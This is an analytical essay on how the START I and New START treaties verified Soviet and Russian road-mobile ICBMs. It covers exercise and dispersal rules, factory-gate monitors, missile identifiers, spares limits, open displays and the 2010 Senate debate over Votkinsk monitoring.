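Within eight hours of an exercise ending, the country that owned the launchers had to report that it was over and how many launchers had not returned to each restricted area. The other side could then send inspectors to carry out a type of count that START I allowed only after an exercise.

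Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, launchers at every base involved had to stay where they were once the exercise ended, except in an emergency. The inspecting side had at most 48 hours after the owner's notice to name the bases it would visit, and less if its team arrived early. It could choose up to 40 percent of the road-mobile bases involved, or one base if 40 percent came to less than one.

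At each chosen base, an escort told the inspectors how many launchers were present and gave them diagrams marked with their locations. The escort also had to account for launchers still elsewhere in the deployment area. For each one, the escort chose whether to give its coordinates or take the inspectors to it. Coordinates let the inspecting side check the spot by satellite, while a visit also let inspectors read the missile's identifier.

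The inspectors then added the launchers at the base to those that had not returned, and compared the total with the declared number. If the owner had declared 36 launchers for a base, 33 present and three absent would match. If inspectors found 34 at the base and the owner had reported three absent, the total would be 37, one more than allowed.

Outside these inspections, a division that had 43 launchers but had declared only 36 could hide the surplus by always keeping seven on routine movements. The count after an exercise would expose this if the owner honestly reported the seven absent launchers. If the owner left them out of its report, inspectors would find 36 and the count would appear correct.

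But the owner would then have to keep the seven launchers hidden. On an ordinary day, a launcher on the road in its deployment area was not suspicious. After an exercise, however, the launchers at the bases involved could not leave, and the owner had accounted for the others. A satellite photograph of one more launcher on the move would be strong evidence of cheating, unless that launcher was relocating. At bases that inspectors did not choose, the ban on leaving could last up to 56 hours, with eight hours for the owner's notice and 48 for the inspecting side to choose.

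The inspecting side could visit only some of the bases, but the owner did not know which. If all eight divisions of a 288-launcher force took part in an exercise, 40 percent came to three bases. Suppose the owner had kept surplus launchers at *k* of the eight bases, and inspectors chose three at random. The probability that they would visit at least one base with a surplus is

$$P = 1 - \binom{8-k}{3} \Big/ \binom{8}{3}$$

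The chance that the inspectors choose at least one base with a surplus is about 38 percent if one base has a surplus, 64 percent if two do and 93 percent if four do. A small surplus at one base would probably escape detection, but an owner that spread a large surplus over several bases would run a serious risk of being caught. The owner also could not move the surplus to another base after learning which three the inspectors had chosen.

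The main weakness was that the owner decided whether to hold an exercise. If it held none, the other side had no right to this kind of inspection. But armies need to train, and routine movements are a poor substitute for emptying several bases at once.

### Operational dispersals

Article XIV gave each side the right to disperse its forces whenever it thought this necessary, with no limit on how often, for how long, or with how many launchers. During such an operational dispersal, road-mobile launchers could leave their deployment areas and go anywhere in the country. All the side's strategic weapons, including submarines and bombers, counted as part of the dispersal.

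The owner had to give notice within 18 hours of the start of a dispersal, with the date, time and reasons. The other side did not have to approve the reasons. The owner could then suspend most treaty notices, inspections and open displays, separately or together, and could also stop destroying the weapons the treaty required it to eliminate. If it stopped, it could count as destroyed only the weapons it had finished destroying when the dispersal began. A separate 1988 agreement still required it to give notice of missile launches, which mattered because an unannounced test during a crisis could look like the start of an attack.

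According to the American commentary, the owner alone decided when an operational dispersal ended, but at that point every deployed road-mobile launcher had to be back in its deployment area or being relocated. Within three days, the owner had to resume its notices and bring the accounts up to date.

The owner had two ways to account for notices it had withheld. It could send all of them, which let the other side reconstruct each relocation and transit, including which missiles had moved. Or it could send new data showing what was at each facility, plus notices for any movements still under way. With the second option, it also had to send the withheld notices about flight tests, missile performance and new types of weapons, since the new data would not contain that information.

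The second option was easier, but it seems to have left a gap in the records of individual missiles. The commentary notes in another context that the treaty's main data exchange did not include missile identifiers. If the owner had moved 20 missiles between bases during the dispersal and all had arrived, the new data would show how many missiles each base held, but not which ones had moved. Inspectors would have to read the identifiers to find that out.

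Inspections and open displays resumed four days after the owner announced the end of the dispersal. The other side could also request up to two displays at mobile missile bases or bomber bases within 30 days of the end, on top of its annual allowance. Each display of road-mobile launchers could cover at most a tenth of those the owner had deployed, so two could cover at most a fifth.

An operational dispersal that began at 06:00 on 1 March and lasted about 40 days could have run as follows:

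- **1 March, 06:00:** Launchers begin to leave their bases. The other side has received no warning.
- **2 March, 00:00:** The owner reaches the 18-hour deadline and reports the dispersal and its reasons. It also announces that it is suspending notices, inspections and displays.
- **2 March to 10 April:** Launchers move around the country. The other side follows them as well as it can with its own satellites.
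- **10 April, 12:00:** The owner announces that the dispersal is over. Its road-mobile launchers are back in their deployment areas or on relocations.
- **13 April:** This is the last day for the owner to resume its notices and send either the withheld notices or the new data.
- **14 April, 12:00:** The other side regains its right to inspections and displays. If it requests a display immediately, the launchers must be in the open by midnight.
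- **10 May:** The period for requesting the two extra displays ends.

In this example, the other side goes 44 days without a right to an inspection or display. For the first 43 days or so, it might not receive the owner's figures.

### Was the exemption too broad?

Article XIV could look like a way for either side to escape verification entirely. A government that wanted to cheat could declare an operational dispersal, turn inspectors away and load spare missiles onto spare launchers for as long as it liked. The treaty did not specify which reasons justified a dispersal. It also required no interval between dispersals, so a government could end one and begin another three days later, before inspections had resumed.

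Without an exemption, a government that feared an attack would have had to announce each relocation a day ahead and let inspectors visit bases while its launchers were leaving them. Soviet plans called for every mobile regiment to leave its base in a crisis. If the treaty had forbidden this, Moscow would probably have refused to sign it, or would have broken it in the first serious crisis. Withdrawing lawfully from the treaty would have been too slow, since it required six months' notice.

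The exemption in Article XIV also left in place the limits on deployed weapons and the ban on interfering with the other side's satellites, according to the treaty text published by the U.S. State Department. It let the owner suspend inspections but did not mention the foreign monitors stationed permanently at missile factories, whom the treaty treated separately. On a plain reading, these monitors could keep counting new missiles throughout the dispersal, so hidden launchers would have had to carry missiles that the owner already had or had built at a secret factory.

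A government also could not use Article XIV in secret, because it had to announce the dispersal and give its reasons. The other side would probably then raise the alert level of its own forces. This makes an operational dispersal a poor cover for a slow build-up of hidden weapons, which depends on the other side noticing nothing unusual. Endless dispersals would amount to openly leaving the treaty, and the other side could then withdraw too. The case for the exemption is therefore stronger than the case against it.

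The rules for returning to normal are harder to defend. After an exercise, the owner had to return its launchers to their restricted areas or account for any that had not returned, and inspectors could count both groups together. After an operational dispersal, which could last longer and cover the whole country, launchers only had to be back in their deployment areas, and the special count did not apply. The two extra displays could show only the launchers inside the chosen restricted areas, and the owner could lawfully have sent the others out on routine movements. The negotiators could have required the same count after operational dispersals without weakening the protection Article XIV was meant to give, because it would not have revealed where the launchers had been during the crisis.

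## Checks on the count: factory gates, identifiers, spares and open displays

In practice, the rules on areas and movements constrained only declared launchers. An undeclared launcher kept in a barn far from any base would not cause a discrepancy in any count, and the other side might never learn that it existed.

START I therefore also regulated what a country would need to build a hidden force. A launcher is useless without a missile, and the missile has to come from a declared factory, a secret workshop or a stock of spares. The treaty put foreign monitors at the gates of missile factories, required an identifying number on every mobile missile, opened certain other plants to inspection and capped the spares. It also let each side ask the other to open the shelters at a mobile missile base so that the inside was visible to satellites.

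### The factory gate

Article XI of START I let each side station permanent monitors at the other's plants that made missiles for mobile launchers, to confirm how many missiles the plants produced. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the American government's commentary on the inspection rules, lists three plants. The United States could monitor Votkinsk in Russia and Pavlograd in Ukraine, where workers completed mobile missiles. The Soviet Union could monitor Promontory, Utah, where workers assembled the first stage of the Peacekeeper (MX). START I treated the Peacekeeper as a mobile missile, although it never went into service on trains. Soviet monitors could also watch a plant at Magna, Utah, but only under the INF Treaty, which covered Votkinsk too.

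These monitors counted missiles, not launchers. START I gave neither side the right to station monitors at factories that built launchers, and it did not open those factories to routine inspections of declared data.

At a monitored missile plant, the host country chose the perimeter and fenced it. The monitors could patrol a strip of land outside the fence at any time, with an escort on duty day and night to drive them, but the monitors could not enter the plant. Anything large enough to hold a missile had to leave through a single portal with no more than one railway line. The plant could have two more road exits, which the monitors could also watch, and four staff exits that were too narrow for a missile or its first stage. No open tunnel, culvert or canal could cross the strip. The host had to warn the monitors before an aircraft landed inside the fence, except in an emergency.

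The monitors decided what to examine by size. Soviet plants shipped each mobile missile sealed in its launch canister, so the two governments set the threshold at 90 percent of the length and diameter of the SS-25's canister. If that canister were 20 metres long and 2 metres across, for example, the threshold would be 18 metres by 1.8 metres. A crate 17 metres long could then leave unexamined, but one 19 metres long and 2 metres wide could not. The 10 percent reduction was meant to cover missiles that left without their canisters, and it also covered any container that could hold an SS-24.

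If a container or vehicle exceeded the threshold, the monitors could check whether it held a missile. The host could put up a building beside the portal for these checks. Monitors could not use cameras themselves, but if they still had doubts about an object, they could ask the escort to take two photographs of it, one for each government.

A canister raised fewer doubts than a crate, because of a counting rule in the treaty text published by the U.S. State Department. From the moment a canister left the plant where workers had installed a missile in it, it counted as containing one until somebody launched the missile or removed it for destruction. The monitors therefore did not need to prove that each canister was full. An owner that sent out an empty one would only have used up part of its own allowance. (The rule exempted canisters that held training models or stood on static display.)

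An owner might have tried to send a missile out in pieces small enough to escape the size test. At plants that made mobile missiles with several warheads, monitors could therefore inspect a limited number of smaller loads, down to the size of a first-stage rocket motor with its nozzle attached. The treaty also prohibited removing such a motor from a mobile missile plant unless it was part of an assembled stage or missile. If the plant planned to make another type of large missile that was not covered by the limits on spares, the owner had to give 180 days' notice before the first one left. The two sides then had to agree on extra checks, which might include imaging that did not damage the missile. Without these steps, the owner could have passed off a mobile missile as something else.

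The inspection rules, as published by the US State Department, allowed each side to list up to 300 monitors, all of them its own citizens. The host could reject a proposed monitor for any reason, but could reject a proposed inspector only for a criminal charge or conviction, or because it had expelled that person before. The American commentary attributes the difference to fear of spying, since monitors stayed longer than inspectors and moved about more freely. The sending country could rotate its monitors up to 34 times a year at each plant. Their workspace at the portal was limited to three buildings with a total floor area of 150 square metres. Each month the team wrote a report in two languages, which could state facts but had to leave judgments about compliance to the governments.

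The country that sent the monitors paid for almost everything they needed, including the lighting along the fence. For ordinary inspections, the host paid for food, lodging and transport, because the governments expected those costs to balance. They did not expect monitoring costs to balance, since the United States could monitor two plants and the Soviet Union only one. If the host moved the fence, however, it had to pay to move the monitoring equipment.

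Monitoring continued even during operational dispersals because, according to the commentary, a break would have reduced confidence in the limits on spare missiles. But flights bringing replacement monitors or cargo needed diplomatic approval during a dispersal, so in a long crisis the same team might have had to stay at the gate for months.

A gate count misses missiles that left the plant before monitors arrived, such as the SS-25s that left Votkinsk before the INF Treaty brought Americans there. It also misses any made at plants without monitors. The treaty addressed the first gap with declarations and an early round of inspections, and part of the second with inspections at other plants.

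### A number on every mobile missile

Article IX required each missile for a mobile launcher to carry a unique identifier. This was the production number, which the manufacturer applied, so the other side did not need to attach its own tag or seal. An inspector could use the number to tell one SS-25 missile from another, but the treaty provided no equivalent for the launchers.

The owner listed the numbers in its movement notices. Inspectors could read them at bases, storage sites and other declared facilities, and again before workers destroyed a missile. Inspectors had no right to read the number of a missile in a silo. They also had no right to read the number of a missile on a launcher that had broken down or otherwise could not return to base, if the escort had given the launcher's coordinates.

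Since the main data exchange did not include the numbers, the inspecting side had to build much of the list itself. It could start between 45 and 165 days after the treaty took effect, when its inspectors made a first round of visits to confirm the declared data. At a road-mobile base, the owner had 18 hours to bring its launchers back, and inspectors could then visit every restricted area. Later missiles would leave the factory through a monitored gate, and the notice of their first transit would include their numbers. If the inspecting side used all its rights, nearly every number its inspectors read after that should already have been on its list.

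Suppose an owner had 288 declared missiles on launchers and secretly added 20 more with new numbers. If it rotated all 308 through the same launchers at random, and inspectors read the nine in one restricted area, the probability of finding at least one unknown number would be

$$P = 1 - \binom{288}{9} \Big/ \binom{308}{9} \approx 0.46$$

A second visit would raise it to about 70 percent. A careful owner would instead copy the number of a declared missile. Inspectors would then detect the copy only if they saw the same number in two places, or in a place the original could not have reached in time.

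A cheating state was safest keeping its hidden missiles away from all declared sites. Inspectors could not then find them by checking identifiers, but the state would have to store, service and guard them without the facilities it had built for that purpose. It also could not replace a worn-out declared missile with a hidden one without forging an identifier.

### Inspections for covert assembly

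An owner could avoid a monitored gate by assembling missiles somewhere else. START I therefore allowed suspect-site inspections to confirm that a plant was not secretly assembling mobile missiles or their first stages.

Inspectors could make suspect-site inspections only at facilities on an agreed list, not wherever they suspected something. A plant was added to the list if it began to make missiles at least as large as a mobile ICBM and had no permanent monitors. A plant was also added when permanent monitoring there ended. Monitors had to leave within about a year after the host announced that production had stopped, so without this rule the host could have closed a production line, waited for them to leave and started it again.

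The inspecting side had to give at least 16 hours' notice before its team landed, but did not have to say where the team would go. The team named the site between four and 24 hours after its announced arrival time. Starting one hour after the time set for naming the site, nothing large enough to hold a forbidden item could leave. The host had nine hours to bring the inspectors to the site, and they could then search all of it. Each side could conduct only one such inspection at a time and no more than two a year at the same plant.

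The owner therefore had at least 20 hours' warning that some inspection was coming. That might be enough time to drive a finished missile away from every listed plant, but hardly enough to remove an assembly line. A sudden departure of large covered trucks would also look suspicious in any satellite images taken at the time.

Besides complete missiles and first stages, the inspectors looked for the solid-fuel rocket motors of first stages. Searching for motors was useful because nobody can assemble such a missile without one, and the motor is smaller and easier to hide. According to the American commentary, the Soviet Union agreed that inspectors could search for motors, but said that for political reasons it could not let the treaty state that the size test was designed to find them. The negotiators instead referred to an "agreed percentage" of the first stage's length, and never wrote down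 a percentage. The Soviet Union would show inspectors an SS-25 first stage in a condition that let them measure the motor from end to end, and this measurement would determine the size used in the test.

These inspections were much weaker than monitoring at a gate. They shared an annual quota of 15 with the inspections that checked declared data, so each visit to a suspect plant meant one fewer visit to a base or storage site. The larger weakness was that the list covered only known plants, and a government that wanted to cheat might use an unknown one. If American satellites detected suspicious activity at an unlisted site, the United States could raise it in the two countries' joint commission and ask for a special visit, but could not insist on one. A secret plant would still need motors, skilled workers and large vehicles, any of which might reveal it to intelligence agencies. The inspection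 rules blocked the cheapest way to assemble missiles secretly, which was to use an existing missile plant.

### Limits on spares

A government could also prepare for breakout without hiding anything by keeping large stocks of legal spares. Article IV limited the number of spares, and Article V banned rapid reload.

| What the treaty limited | Limit for each side | Breakout route |
|---|---|---|
| Non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers | 250, including at most 125 for trains | Stockpiling missiles to arm spare launchers or reload used ones |
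| Non-deployed mobile launchers | 110, including at most 18 on rails | Keeping a second fleet ready for missiles |
| Spares at a mobile base's maintenance facility | Two missiles and two launchers of each type, stored separately | Arming many extra launchers at a base within hours |
| Transporter-loaders | 30 in total; two of each type in a deployment area; six outside deployment areas and test ranges | Loading many launchers in the field at once |
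| Rapid reload | Banned, together with systems for it | Firing a second wave from the same launchers |

A new mobile weapon needs both a missile and a launcher, so the smaller stock sets the limit. With 250 spare missiles and 110 spare launchers, an owner could add at most 110 complete weapons. The owner could use the other 140 missiles only to reload launchers that had already fired. Adding 110 weapons would increase the example force of 288 launchers by 38 percent. If all 110 were SS-25s, they would carry 110 warheads, less than 2 percent of the 6,000 that each side could have. This may explain why both governments accepted such a generous allowance of spares.

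The limit at bases did the most to restrict how quickly the owner could add weapons. If all eight of the example force's bases held their full allowance, crews could assemble 16 extra weapons without bringing anything in from outside. The other 94 would need missiles from storage sites at least 100 kilometres beyond the deployment areas, and satellites might see those missiles on the way. The owner also could not fill a base with new launchers and describe them as empty, because once two spare launchers of a type were at the maintenance facility, any further new one that arrived there counted as deployed with a missile inside, even if it was empty.

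The transporter-loader limit did little against a gradual build-up. Suppose all 30 vehicles were in place and each took four hours to load one missile, the shortest time that would not count as rapid reload. They could load 110 launchers in four rounds, or 16 hours. Over a few weeks, even a handful of loaders would be enough. In the first hours of a war, though, crews trying to load hundreds of launchers would have to wait for the next free vehicle. The treaty also allowed transporter-loaders only for single-warhead missiles, which ruled out using them for a ten-warhead missile like the SS-24.

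The treaty banned rapid reload and also banned producing, testing and deploying systems for it. A ban on rapid reload during a war would do little by itself, since a government fighting a nuclear war is unlikely to worry about a treaty. But without tests, a government could not be confident that its crews could reload under attack, and practice with large missiles would be hard to hide.

A limit on spare missiles, like a limit on deployed ones, depends on the other side's ability to count them. The treaty helped by restricting each side to 50 storage and repair sites for all its ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles. But inspectors had only 15 inspections a year to cover all types of declared data and suspect plants. A storage site might hold dozens of missiles under one roof, and inspectors visiting it would learn nothing about the missiles in transit that day. The Senate Intelligence Committee's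 reservations about non-deployed mobile ICBMs therefore seem reasonable, even though the factory monitors gave the United States a good figure for new production.

### Opening the roofs

Under Article XII, each side could ask the other to open the shelters that hid its launchers from satellites. A request could cover one or more restricted areas at a single road-mobile base, as long as no more than 10 percent of the owner's deployed road-mobile launchers were based in those areas. The owner had to open every shelter roof in those areas and place the launchers next to the shelters or halfway out of them, without nets or covers.

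The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it, so the roofs would be open for at least six hours. The requesting side chose when to ask, so it could aim for a period with daylight, a satellite overhead and a forecast of clear skies. If something such as a disaster prevented the display, the request was not used up.

Each side could request up to seven open displays a year, counting those of road-mobile launchers, missile trains and bombers together. It could not request more than two a year at the same base, or request one at a base it had chosen for an inspection until the inspectors had left.

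Consider again the force of 288 launchers, with 32 restricted areas of nine launchers each. Ten percent is 28 launchers after rounding down, so one request can cover three areas with 27 launchers between them. A given area has a 3 in 32 chance of being in a random request, and a 29 in 32 chance of being left out. If the other side uses all seven requests on road-mobile launchers, the probability that it sees a given area at least once during the year is

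$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{29}{32}\right)^7 \approx 0.50$$

If the same policy continued for three years, the probability would be about 87 percent. If the requesting side spent three of its seven requests on trains and bombers, the one-year probability would fall to about 33 percent.

The calculation treats every request as an independent random draw. The three areas had to belong to the same base, but if each of the eight bases has four areas, a request has a 1 in 8 chance of choosing a given area's base and a 3 in 4 chance of including that area, which still gives 3 in 32. The limit of two requests per base slightly raises the chance that a given area is seen, because it spreads the requests over more bases.

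The requesting side could improve its chances further by choosing seven different bases. The probability for a given area would then be 7/8 times 3/4, or about 66 percent. But the commander of a base that had already held a display would know that it was safe for the rest of the year. Repeating a base now and then would cover fewer areas but leave every commander unsure, at least until his base received a second request. The 10 percent limit also left one area closed in each request, because each base had four areas and a request could cover only three.

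Even a perfect satellite photograph of a chosen area might not reveal a surplus launcher, because the owner had up to 12 hours to open the roofs and Article XII did not forbid launchers from leaving in the meantime. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could travel 480 kilometres in that time, more than the width of the largest permitted deployment area. The chance of finding a violation may therefore be lower than the 50 percent chance that an area is displayed.

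A display also could not show launchers that were already out on routine movements or hidden under trees, and the satellites could not read identifiers or see inside the launch canisters. But a display could establish that a given site did not hold more launchers than it should at that moment. An owner with surplus launchers would have to be ready to send them away at any time of the year, and satellites could photograph each hurried departure.

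When inspectors chose a road-mobile base for a check of its declared data, the owner had 24 hours to bring all the base's launchers back to their restricted areas, including those on routine movements. The only exceptions were launchers at the maintenance facility, on relocations, or unable to return because of a breakdown or some other event outside the owner's control. The inspectors then chose one restricted area to search, along with the maintenance facility, and could read the missile identifiers there.

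They searched only one area, but the recall also helped with checking for launchers on the roads. Launchers in the other areas had to stay there until six hours after the opening briefing, which could last up to an hour. During that time, nearly every launcher from the base should have been in its area, so a satellite photograph of one driving through the deployment area would need an explanation, much as it would after an exercise. A recall and search, combined with well-timed satellite photographs, was a stronger test than a display, but it used up part of the quota of 15 inspections.

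### The production ledger

Together, these rules let each side keep a ledger of the other's mobile forces. It would start with the number of launchers that existed when the treaty took effect, add those built since then and subtract those destroyed. The result was the number that had to be at declared places or on permitted journeys:

$$\text{launchers to be accounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{produced} - \text{eliminated}$$

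The same sum worked for missiles, except that the owner could also use up missiles in test flights. With numbers invented for illustration, the two ledgers might have looked like this after five years:

| Entry | Launchers | Missiles | How the other side could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 350 | 430 | Declared data and the first round of inspections |
| Produced | +40 | +60 | For missiles, monitors at the factory gate; for launchers, the owner's reports and satellites |
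| Eliminated | −30 | −25 | Inspectors who watched the destruction |
| Fired in tests | 0 | −15 | Launch notices and remote sensors |
| To be accounted for | 360 | 450 | Declared data, inspections and displays |

If 288 launchers were deployed, each with a missile, this owner should have 72 spare launchers and 162 spare missiles, both within the treaty limits. If its declarations showed only 150 spare missiles, analysts would want to know where the other 12 were, even if no satellite had photographed them. This was the main advantage over the area rules, under which analysts could detect a problem only when someone saw a launcher in the wrong place.

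The count had to be as reliable for missiles removed as for missiles added, because an owner could otherwise report a missile as destroyed and hide it. *START I*, an American legal analysis, describes how inspectors prevented this. The owner gave 30 days' notice. Inspectors measured the missile in its canister, read its identifier and watched while workers burned or blew up its stages. Workers also had to crush, cut or blow up parts such as the nozzles and motor cases. The owner could keep the warheads.

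For road-mobile launchers, workers had to destroy the mechanism that raised and launched the missile, along with the supports that levelled the truck, and cut at least 0.78 metres off the chassis. The owner could then use the truck for other work, but could not reattach the pieces. The negotiators banned reattachment because Soviet workers had welded sections back onto some vehicles after eliminating SS-23 launchers under the INF Treaty.

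The count of missiles was more reliable than the count of launchers, because foreign inspectors watched the missiles leave the factory and could track them by number. This made up for much of the weakness in the launcher count. A country that secretly built 50 extra launchers would still need 50 missiles for them. Inspectors would count any missiles that left a monitored plant, and taking them from declared spares would leave fewer spares than the country had declared.

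An error in the opening stock was much harder to find. If the Soviet Union had hidden 20 missiles before monitors arrived and left them out of its first declaration, every later entry could be correct and the ledger would still balance. Neither a gate count nor a witnessed elimination would reveal the hidden missiles. The United States could find them only through intelligence, or by catching one while it was being moved.

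## What New START kept and dropped

START I expired in December 2009, and the American and Russian presidents signed its successor, New START, in Prague four months later. New START dropped nearly all the rules on where a mobile launcher could drive and relied instead on a shared record of individual missiles. Each missile carried a number, and its owner had to report when it left the factory, when it reached its destination, and when a crew put it on a launcher or took it off.

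The New START entries in the table below come mainly from the treaty text, *New START Treaty*, and the US government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

| Subject | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed mobile ICBMs | At most 1,100 | No separate limit; they count toward 1,550 for all deployed warheads |
| Home of deployed launchers | Restricted areas of at most 5 square kilometres and ten launchers | Basing areas at a declared ICBM base; Article IV sets no maximum size or number |
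| Where deployed launchers can travel | Deployment areas of at most 125,000 square kilometres, with exceptions | No restriction |
| Relocations | At most 15 percent of launchers, or five, at once; notice before and after | No limit on numbers; the owner updates the shared database |
| Dispersals | Time limits and special counts for exercises; most checks can stop in a crisis | No separate article |
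| Open displays | Up to seven a year | No article provides for them |
| Spare missiles for mobile launchers | At most 250 | No limit on numbers; only at listed kinds of facility, or in transit for up to 30 days |
| Spare mobile launchers | At most 110 | Count toward 800 for all launchers and heavy bombers |
| Systems for rapid reload | Banned | Banned |
| Missile factories | Permanent monitors at the gate | No monitors; notice 48 hours before a solid-fuel missile leaves |
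| Identifiers | On missiles for mobile launchers | On all ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers |
| Empty mobile launcher at a base | Generally counts as holding a missile | Counts as non-deployed; notice within five days of a change |
| Short-notice inspections | 28 a year | 18 a year |

New START allowed 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I. The Congressional Research Service treats the two quotas as equivalent because ten of the 18 inspections combined two jobs that START I had split between separate visits, so 18 visits could cover 28 jobs. But the inspected country still faced ten fewer surprise visits a year.

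### Freedom to roam

Article IV required each side to base its deployed mobile launchers at ICBM bases, but the treaty did not restrict where those launchers could be located. In the American commentary, a launcher is based where it gets its long-term support and located wherever it happens to be. Deployed launchers could therefore leave for the field, much as submarines leave port. The Congressional Research Service's summary wrongly describes them as "located only at ICBM bases", which would have barred them from ever leaving.

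Under START I's area rules, a launcher photographed far outside its deployment area was suspect unless a notice explained it. New START removed this feature, which had been the most useful part of those rules. A deployed launcher could now lawfully be anywhere in Russia's roughly 17 million square kilometres without notice, so the same photograph would no longer suggest a violation.

The treaty restricted spare missiles and empty launchers more tightly than deployed ones. They had to stay at listed kinds of facility, such as storage sites, repair sites and test ranges, or be in transit between facilities for no more than 30 days. Satellites could do little to enforce this for launchers, because a photograph does not show whether the canister on a truck holds a missile. The owner could claim that almost any launcher on the road was a deployed one on patrol.

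New START also had no counterpart to START I's article on operational dispersals. Launchers had no boundary to cross, so they did not need permission to leave their areas in a crisis. Article VIII obliged a party to reassure the other side if its own actions might look ambiguous, for example by giving advance information about a rise in readiness. This duty was weak because each party judged for itself whether its actions were ambiguous. The other side could still raise concerns in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes. In exceptional cases, a party could also declare a facility temporarily exempt from inspection.

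New START tightened the rule on concealment. START I had let crews hide launchers at bases and throughout deployment areas, but New START's exemption covered only bases and shelters against the weather. Read literally, the treaty barred a crew from putting camouflage netting over a launcher in a forest if this impeded verification. The negotiators are very unlikely to have meant this, since under the American commentary launchers in the field were to operate "unhampered".

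### A record for each missile

START I generally counted a launcher as loaded, whether or not it held a missile. According to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a State Department fact sheet, empty Peacekeeper silos therefore counted as deployed launchers, as did 96 tubes on four submarines that could no longer fire ballistic missiles. Two identical missiles could also lie side by side in a bunker, with one counted as deployed and the other as a spare.

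New START counted a launcher as deployed only if it held a missile. (Test launchers and a few other kinds were always non-deployed.) The count now matched the real state of the force, but a crew could change that state in an afternoon by installing or removing a missile. The owner therefore had to send a notice within five days of each change.

These notices were useful because they referred to numbered missiles. New START extended START I's identifiers from mobile missiles to every ICBM, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber, and the shared database recorded which numbers were at which facility.

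Suppose the database listed nine missiles at a basing area and inspectors found nine. If they had only totals, they would have had to accept the count, but a list of the missiles' identifying numbers could let them discover that one of the nine belonged at a storage site 1,000 kilometres away, or was not on the list at all.

Each side could make ten Type One inspections a year at bases and eight Type Two inspections at places such as storage sites, repair sites and test ranges. At an ICBM base, the escorts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide everything but their number. Inspectors had no right to search the countryside for launchers.

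The last part of the new system was the combined limit of 800 on deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers. A separate limit allowed 700 deployed missiles and bombers. If a side had *D* deployed, the number of spare launchers and bombers it could own was

$$S \leq 800 - D$$

New START's limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers left a side with 700 deployed room for 100 spares of every kind, including test launchers and submarine tubes under repair. START I had allowed 110 for mobile launchers alone. A side with a smaller deployed force could keep more spares. According to *New START Treaty*, a timeline by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, Russia declared 528 deployed missiles and bombers in September 2014 and 911 launchers and bombers in total, so 383 were non-deployed. With the same deployed force, it could have kept 272 when the limits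 took effect in 2018.

Only 100 of those 272 spares could have served for breakout, because loading the first 172 would just have brought Russia up to the permitted 700. Declared launchers and bombers could take either side at most 100 above that limit, or about 14 percent, however it divided its force. To go further, a side had to build more launchers or have hidden some already.

### From the factory to the forest

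To see how the notices fitted together, suppose Russia builds an SS-27, the successor to the SS-25, at its Votkinsk plant and sends it first to a storage site and then to a base.

- **1 June, 09:00:** Russia notifies the United States that a solid-fuel missile will leave the plant in 48 hours. American analysts can plan satellite coverage of the exit and the route.
- **3 June, 09:00:** The missile leaves in its launch canister. It is now subject to the treaty as a non-deployed ICBM, but does not count toward either the 700 or the 800.
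- **By 3 July:** The missile has to reach a declared facility. Russia reports its arrival, and the database lists its identifier at the storage site, where inspectors can look for it on a Type Two visit.
- **1 September:** After the missile has travelled to the base, a crew there installs it on an empty launcher. The launcher already counted toward the 800. The missile now counts toward the 700, and its warheads count toward the 1,550.
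- **By 6 September:** Russia reports the change.
- **From then on:** The launcher can drive anywhere in Russia without notice. When it is at its base, inspectors can read the missile's identifier on a Type One visit.
- **10 March:** A crew removes the missile for maintenance. Both missile and launcher become non-deployed, and Russia has until 15 March to report this.

A missile that follows this path leaves a record at every stage except on patrol. But Russia supplies all the entries in the database. If it sent a missile out without notice, no American would be at the gate to see it, and the database would still look complete. Satellites might detect an unannounced shipment, or an inspector might later find a number that was not on the list.

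### Why the negotiators loosened the rules

In July 2009, the two presidents instructed their negotiators to make verification simpler and cheaper than under START I, and the treaty's preamble repeats this aim. Saving money is a good reason to remove permanent monitors from a factory, but it hardly explains why the treaty dropped limits on relocation, which cost little to observe.

Russia had a stronger objection to those limits. They applied to both countries on paper but restricted only Russia, because by 2009 the United States had no mobile ICBMs. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russia pressed for looser treatment partly for this reason. Russian officials also argued that mobile missiles made their forces more likely to survive an attack, and the American side agreed that this was stabilising.

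In the 1980s, the United States proposed banning mobile ICBMs partly because it couldn't find and target them in a war. By 2010, it accepted their ability to hide as a reason not to place special restrictions on them, because a government that expects its missiles to survive has less cause to fire early in a crisis. This argument was just as good in 1991, but by 2010 Washington was much less worried about hidden stocks of missiles.

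Two things had reduced that worry. American monitors and inspectors had followed the Russian force through 15 years of START I, so the United States had a starting figure it trusted. Russia was also adding fewer than ten new missiles a year to its force, while the Soviet Union had produced dozens a year in the 1980s. Some estimates suggested that Russia would struggle to keep even the 700 deployed missiles and bombers New START allowed.

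Both reasons were sound in 2010, but they could weaken with time. A trusted count from 2009 becomes less useful each year that nobody monitors the factory gate, and New START did not limit production. There was already a 16-month gap between START I's expiry and the start of new inspections in April 2011. At ten missiles a year, about 13 could have left the factory in that gap, too few to matter much in a force of several hundred.

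### The Senate dispute

The Senate held more than 20 hearings on New START before approving it on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. Much of the debate was about missile defence, but critics also attacked the treaty's treatment of mobile missiles.

#### Votkinsk

New START ended the United States' right to keep monitors at the gate of the Votkinsk plant. In response to concerns about this loss, the administration pointed to the required notice 48 hours before each missile left the plant, which would help satellites follow it. Monitors also had little left to see. One American inspector described the work as "very monotonous", with months passing between missiles.

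A notice tells a satellite operator when to look for a missile that Russia has chosen to declare. The monitors were there for the missiles that Russia might choose not to declare. Suppose satellites had a 20 percent chance of detecting each unannounced shipment, and each shipment carried one missile. The chance that *n* shipments would all escape is

$$P = 0.8^n$$

The chance of escape is about 33 percent for five missiles and about 1 percent for 20, so large-scale cheating would be risky for the cheater even without monitors. But satellites, unlike a monitor at the gate, have predictable gaps in coverage. A careful owner would move missiles during those gaps, so the true chance of escape could be much higher.

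The critics were right that this was a serious loss, and the notices did not make up for it. The administration could reasonably reply that the loss mattered less when Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year. It would have been wiser to keep the right to bring monitors back if production rose above an agreed level.

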